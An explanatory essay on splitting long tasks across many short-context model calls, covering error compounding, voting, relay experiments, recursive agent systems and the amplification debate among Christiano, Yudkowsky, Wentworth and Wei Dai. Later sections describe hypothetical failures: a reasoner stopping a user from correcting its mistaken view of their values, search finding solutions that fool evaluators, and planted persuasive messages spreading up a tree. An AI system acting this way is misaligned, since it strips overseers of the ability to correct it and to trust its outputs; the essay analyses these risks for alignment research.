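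The models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of the two. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up each number. Keeping track of the state while doing something else seems to have caused most of the errors.

The researchers tested whether earlier mistakes made later ones more likely by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had last reported. Accuracy fell somewhat even when all the previous answers were right, so length alone reduces accuracy. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect after a correct history but still did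 worse after a faulty one.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text as it has gone so far, so a text full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. The Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering didn't show the effect even when every previous answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

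Deleting all but the most recent turns also helped the models that didn't reason first. This supports giving each step to a fresh call. A call that sees only the current total can't be influenced by the wrong answers before it. But if that total is already wrong, a call that adds to it correctly will still pass on a wrong total.

Voting helped much less here than in the Towers of Hanoi. When Gemma 3 12B had to add two numbers per turn, a vote among many quick answers was only slightly better than a single answer. One answer with written reasoning did much better for the same number of tokens. Without written reasoning, the models usually failed at two additions, and voting can't fix a step if a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one.

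With written reasoning, some models could do many additions in one turn. GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best of these 2025 models, reached 432. If GPT-5's errors were spread evenly, it would make about one mistake in 9,800 steps, and its chance of completing a million steps without a mistake would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁴. If each step were instead a separate call with the same error rate, and errors were independent, repeating each call until one answer led by two votes would raise that chance to about 99%.

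### Ten minutes on a problem

All of these tasks have a fixed rule for the next step. So do the Go and satisfiability searches, which Yang and colleagues taught through worked examples, and the team tests by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who fixed the order of messages in advance. Workers on a harder task may have to find a suitable way to divide it.

Ought, a non-profit research lab, tested this with people between September and November 2018. In its relay game, programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. One simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to read the shared notes and code, add something useful, and leave the problem to the next player, who had never seen it before.

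The 103 players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while Ought expected a single player to need between 20 and 90 minutes. But the players spread their time unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Most players were new to the game, and nobody measured how long the same problems took people working alone. So the results suggest that relays of inexperienced players are inefficient, but they don't show that people can't learn to work well in relays.

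The problems with hand-overs are more informative than the score. One player sometimes opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and needed the full ten minutes to read them. That player made the most progress when the notes described a job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some teams began labelling their notes so that later players would know what to skip, and some players spent their turns tidying the notes and writing next steps.

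In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one problem without solving it. At the end, their code still contained a single wrong line, which recorded a number's first digit as unused. Ten minutes was too little time for a player to understand the program and search it for mistakes. Voting would have been hard to use because players would have written different notes and code. Instead, someone would have needed to notice that checking the code was a useful next job.

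### When the model chooses how to divide the work

Meyerson and colleagues tried to automate this choice in a small, early experiment on multiplication. GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a problem into two smaller ones and combine the answers. Other calls voted for the best proposal, and the system repeated this up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. The model had to choose the decomposition, but textbooks describe many ways to break up a multiplication.

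*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a more general system. Software stores a long prompt outside the main model's context, and the model receives only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes a program that can search the text, split it, and call other models on the pieces. The results stay in the program's memory, so the main model doesn't have to read them all. In the tests with GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls.

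On one task, the answer depended on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 with the stored prompt but no sub-calls, 58.0 with one level of sub-calls, and 76.0 with three levels. But the pairs can be compared in any order, so the task tests how well the system handles a large amount of work rather than a long sequence of dependent steps.

More levels also give errors more chances to spread. On a task that used most of the entries one at a time, Qwen3-Coder, a different model, scored 48.0 with one level, 26.0 with two and 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues found that it often made syntax errors in its programs and that the sub-calls repeated these errors.

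Their test closest to a long serial computation is LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose parts depend on each other. They ran the system on it with GPT-5.2, first without help and then with instructions on how to break up the problems.

| Problems solved (%) | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive system | Recursive system with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
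| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

Without instructions, the system did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone in mathematics and computer science. With instructions, it drew a graph of how the parts of a problem depended on each other and solved them one by one. The way the model divided the problem therefore made a large difference in those two subjects, and fresh contexts alone weren't enough. The gains in chess and logic may come largely from the ability to run programs. We can't rule this out because the test didn't include a version with programs but no sub-calls.

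Several groups are trying to train models to divide problems well. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to delegate, what to ask its copies, whether to run them one after another or in parallel, and how to combine their results. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) notes that rewarding solved subtasks doesn't show whether those were the right subtasks to create, so it adds a reward that trains the agent to evaluate the work. This reward helps little when the subtasks are shallow and nearly independent, but more when they depend on each other.

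*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) finds that ordinary training does little to teach models how to divide a long context, and that trial and error is too slow on a modest budget. Instead, it trains a model on worked examples of two patterns. For counting or searching, each agent passes half of its material to helpers, which forms a tree. For tasks where order matters, such as tracking a variable, the agents work through the material in sequence, which forms a chain. People designed both patterns, though the model still has to recognise which one a new task needs.

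Fresh contexts also have a drawback that the formula for independent errors omits. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a helper can't see the main agent's context, so the main agent has to repeat whatever the helper needs to know. If 1,000 helpers each need the same 2,000 tokens of background, they read two million tokens before doing any work. Leaving out some of that background saves tokens but may cause every helper to make the same mistake.

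*Harness as a Language* (2026) tests a chain of agents on StuLife, a benchmark where it is hard to predict what later agents will need. StuLife simulates a student's semester as 1,284 tasks in a fixed order, and 207 of them require information from more than 50 tasks earlier. Each agent can end its turn by calling a successor with the original inputs, as in tail recursion. With GPT-5.4 nano, the chain did better on the long-range tasks than an agent with ordinary helpers or one with a separate memory system. On task 1,282, which the researchers examined closely, the chain succeeded in all three runs, the agent with the memory system in one, and the agent with helpers in none. The benchmark supplies the order of the tasks, but the agents must work out what to pass on.

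## Whether emulating a machine shows that the reasoners can think it through

In the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, the model never had to find the strategy, because the researchers put it into every prompt. The reasoners in the emulation proofs have even less to work out, since a machine's table tells them what to do at every step. Yet these proofs seem to support a sweeping claim about what short-context reasoners can do:

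1. A reasoner can follow a machine's transition rule.
2. With enough calls, reasoners who follow such rules can run any program.
3. Some program does the task.
4. So some arrangement of calls does the task.

### An argument that works for any clerk

The argument's conclusion follows from its premises. The emulation constructions support the premise that the reasoners can run any program, as long as the messages are long enough to hold the information they must carry and no reasoner makes a mistake.

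But the argument only requires the reasoners to look up entries in a table, so it works just as well for clerks who know nothing about the task. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares such clerks to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

Somebody also has to supply the program. Knowing that a program for designing vaccines exists doesn't help if nobody has it. The clerks could run a program that searches for it, but then somebody has to supply the search program. The crudest search tries every program in turn. If the right one is 100 bits long, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ to try, and somebody still has to recognise a good vaccine. A search program clever enough to avoid this would itself be a powerful AI.

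Suppose the program is a simple chess engine that looks four half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn. With thirty legal moves in every position, this takes 837,931 calls. The 810,000 clerks at the bottom each score one position with a fixed formula, such as adding up the values of the pieces. Each clerk above them gets thirty scores and returns the highest or the lowest, depending on whose turn it is. If the instructions represent positions as strings of digits, the clerks don't need to know that the game is chess.

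Suppose someone changes the scoring formula so that losing a queen counts as a gain. The clerks work as carefully as before, but the tree now picks losing moves. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made this point about tree search in general. As long as the workers do their duty, the result depends on whether search is the right method and whether the scoring formula is good, not on the workers' intentions.

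The theorems about amplification have the same gap. In their proofs, people step through a Turing machine, which is why Shah, in the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, found the debate proof more convincing. Hubinger defended the theorems as analogies for how powerful the schemes are in theory.

This is a reasonable defence if the question is about computational power, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether to trust the answers. The debate proof has a similar limit when the debate is about a program's run. The judge can learn from two debaters which move the chess engine chose without learning whether the engine chooses good moves.

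### The Chinese Room bureaucracy

Yudkowsky's objection is about trust. Christiano had described to him a large tree of people who each live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole process. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system could understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. But the person would then have no control over the replies, and couldn't choose the dish if the messages were about ordering dinner.

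Good intentions have the same problem, because people can apply them only to things they understand. If the tree as a whole understands something that no member does, the members' good intentions don't guide what the tree does with it. Letting the members break the rules wouldn't help, because a clerk who may write a different symbol whenever it seems right still doesn't know which symbols serve a bad purpose.

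Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to use it in a design. The workers start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He doesn't see how they could invent the method without running a program far smarter than themselves, and if they ran one, nobody in the tree could be sure what else it was optimising for.

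A commenter made a similar argument about the problem of scanning a human brain and running it on a computer. Solving it would take a good scientist at least a year of reasoning, including new ideas built on earlier ones. The commenter feared that very short calls could do this only if the people acted as "human transistors" in a larger mind.

Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, would really fail to match one scientist who thinks for a year. The commenter thought they would probably succeed, because a week is long enough to spend a day or two catching up and still add something, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though their combined time is about 190 years. They would have no time to catch up, which was also a problem for some of Ought's relay players. No single person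 could hold the knowledge, so it would have to exist in the pattern of messages.

### Steps that a reasoner can endorse

Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can together carry out a harmful optimisation. He has also written that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned, so he doesn't assume that combining aligned agents produces an aligned system. He told Yudkowsky that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" but results from specific pressures in a system. He wants to start with weak agents that aren't pursuing anything harmful, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing a harmful optimisation, and repeat.

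This plan rules out the shortcut in the universality argument, because reasoners who run a powerful program that nobody understands may introduce the kind of optimisation that Christiano wants to keep out. He therefore needs the stronger claim that people can divide hard tasks into small steps that each of them can understand and endorse.

He suggested how this could work for a scientific theory that is too large for one person to keep in mind. One person is responsible for constraint A and another for constraint B. A third can reason about "the theory that satisfies both A and B" and ask about the details only when they matter. Christiano asked for an example of something people can do when one person has all the knowledge that they couldn't do when it is spread out in this way.

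Flashes of insight may be something the tree can't reproduce, because nobody knows how to break them into steps. Christiano proposes searching through many possible solutions and having the tree evaluate each one. However, a large search may also find solutions that fool the evaluators. If they wrongly approve one bad solution in a million, a search through a billion bad solutions will find about a thousand that pass. Christiano points out that the evaluation can be a much larger process than the search. His proposal then depends on whether people can evaluate solutions securely in small steps.

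Steps that look harmless can also cause trouble. Christiano gives the example of a reasoner that tries to help a user by asking two sub-questions, "What does the user want?" and "What behaviour is best according to those values?" If the first answer is slightly wrong, the best behaviour according to it might include stopping the user from correcting the mistake. He would rather ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user. Many people would probably have endorsed the original questions, so having reasoners endorse each step protects only against problems they can recognise.

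Short contexts make such problems harder to recognise. Christiano wants some of the reasoners to see very little, partly because a short message has less room for content that could manipulate its reader. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objects that this may also take away the knowledge that makes people trustworthy. For example, a skilled translator can't write down everything she knows about a language, and she loses most of her skill if she sees one word at a time, because she needs a whole sentence in context to use much of what she knows.

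Wei Dai thinks the same is true of understanding what somebody wants. A person asked to help a user make money would normally realise that the user doesn't want anyone to hack into a bank. A tree of reasoners who each see a fragment of the request might take it literally. Christiano considers this a failure of competence, since the system is still trying to help. He doesn't expect the reasoners to model users well at first, but he hopes to find a small set of reasoning skills that don't lead to harmful optimisation and that let the tree get better at such tasks as it grows.

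Wei Dai then asked why this needed people. If instructions can tell people with tiny contexts how to detect an ambiguous request, a programmer could give those instructions to a computer. Christiano gave two reasons to keep the tree. Training could turn a very slow procedure into a fast model, and people can do more than hand-written code even when they see very little. The first reason would apply to clerks too. Only the second depends on the reasoners' own judgement, and it weakens as their contexts shrink.

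### Problems that may not split

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a tree can trivially be made to do things by having each person act as a transistor, but that this is useless for alignment. He also doubts the alternative of having people divide up the problem, because he thinks they are generally bad at doing this for hard problems.

Suppose a business owner who knows what the business needs works with a lawyer who knows contract law. Wentworth expects them to write a worse contract together than one person who knew both. He has seen the same thing with product designers and programmers. An engineer who agrees with him describes design teams whose members have to keep explaining things to each other, because a problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm. If the person responsible for the laser knows nothing about the algorithm, nobody sees that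 solution.

Wentworth accepts that many problems can be divided, giving assembly lines and competitive markets as examples, and that a large group can achieve more than one person. But he thinks that alignment requires dividing nearly every problem that comes up, including the sub-problems, and that a single problem nobody can divide may be enough to ruin the result.

Another problem with large trees is that persuasive messages travel furthest. Suppose a reasoner near the bottom ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If one call in a million produces such a message, a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ calls produces about 10²⁴ of them. At each level, the reasoners pass on the messages they find most convincing, which may not be the true ones. This can happen even if every reasoner means well. Christiano had listed the same kind of selection among the pressures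 he worries about.

Wentworth warned readers that his criticism was deliberately one-sided, and others disagreed with parts of it. Shah pointed out that an organisation made of copies of one AI model can develop a good way of working together once and use it everywhere, while a company has to teach it to every employee. Wentworth agreed that this was an advantage but wanted people to test it.

Wei Dai argued that economists usually trace the inefficiency of organisations to conflicting interests, which identical copies wouldn't have. Wentworth replied that it is hard to work out who contributed what even when everyone has the same goal. In support, another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but still spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They saved most of that time by charging a dollar for each one-in-a-million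 chance of catching covid. They could see from the price how much a risk mattered to the others, which they hadn't been able to learn through honesty alone.

These examples come from people's experience at work and at home, and nobody measured how often hard problems split. In 2018 Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to divide a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without acting as transistors, and he hoped for good experimental demonstrations within one or two years. When somebody asked two years later, he replied that they hadn't appeared. He thought progress on easier physics questions was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. A test with today's language models would need a different task, because their training data may already include the method.

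### The engine and the explanation

A small chess position shows what each side has in mind. White has a king on g1, a knight on d5, and pawns on f2, g2 and h3. Black has a king on e8, a rook on a8, and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White is thinking of moving the knight to c7, which puts the king in check. A tree that explains whether this is a good move might ask:

| Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|
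| What does the knight attack from c7? | The king on e8 and the rook on a8 |
| Can Black capture the knight at once? | No, no Black piece can reach c7 |
| Can Black save the rook? | No, Black has to move the king, and no king move protects the rook |
| Can the knight escape after taking the rook? | No, Black can move the king to d7 and then c6, where it guards both ways out of the corner |

White therefore gets a rook for a knight, which players usually consider a good trade. Anyone who knows how the pieces move can check these answers and see why each one matters. The engine that looks four half-moves ahead would also score the move well, but too highly, because it would stop with the knight still in the corner and count White a knight ahead, although Black can capture the knight on the eighth half-move.

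If somebody changed the goal to losing, the engine's clerks wouldn't notice. The reasoners in the explaining tree probably would if they were asked how White could lose the knight as quickly as possible, but this depends on how much they see. A reasoner who gets only the question "Which of b6 and c7 can a king on c6 reach?" can't tell whose plan the answer helps. If a tree divides an explanation finely enough, its reasoners, like the clerks, won't notice that the goal has changed.

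Wentworth's worry also applies here. If the reasoner at the top doesn't think to ask whether the knight can escape, the tree will conclude that White wins a rook for nothing. The mistake will be in the list of questions, even though every answer in the tree is correct. An experienced player would probably remember to ask in a position this small, but it may be much harder to know which questions are missing in a problem that nobody fully understands.

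Other good moves may have no short explanation. A strong engine might choose a quiet king move because it leads to slightly better positions in a million lines of play. The reasoners could go through all those lines by hand, which would make them clerks again. They could also trust the engine because of its record, or play a weaker move that they can explain.

Trusting an engine's record makes sense in chess, because the rules define a win and a few thousand games would expose a bad engine. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He thinks its search stays directed at the right goal because it has a precise measure of success. But nobody could try out a program's plan for reorganising a country's power supply thousands of times before relying on it. The reasoners would then have a stronger reason to insist on a plan they could explain, but they couldn't give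 up much speed to get one. Christiano thinks that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a scheme like his.
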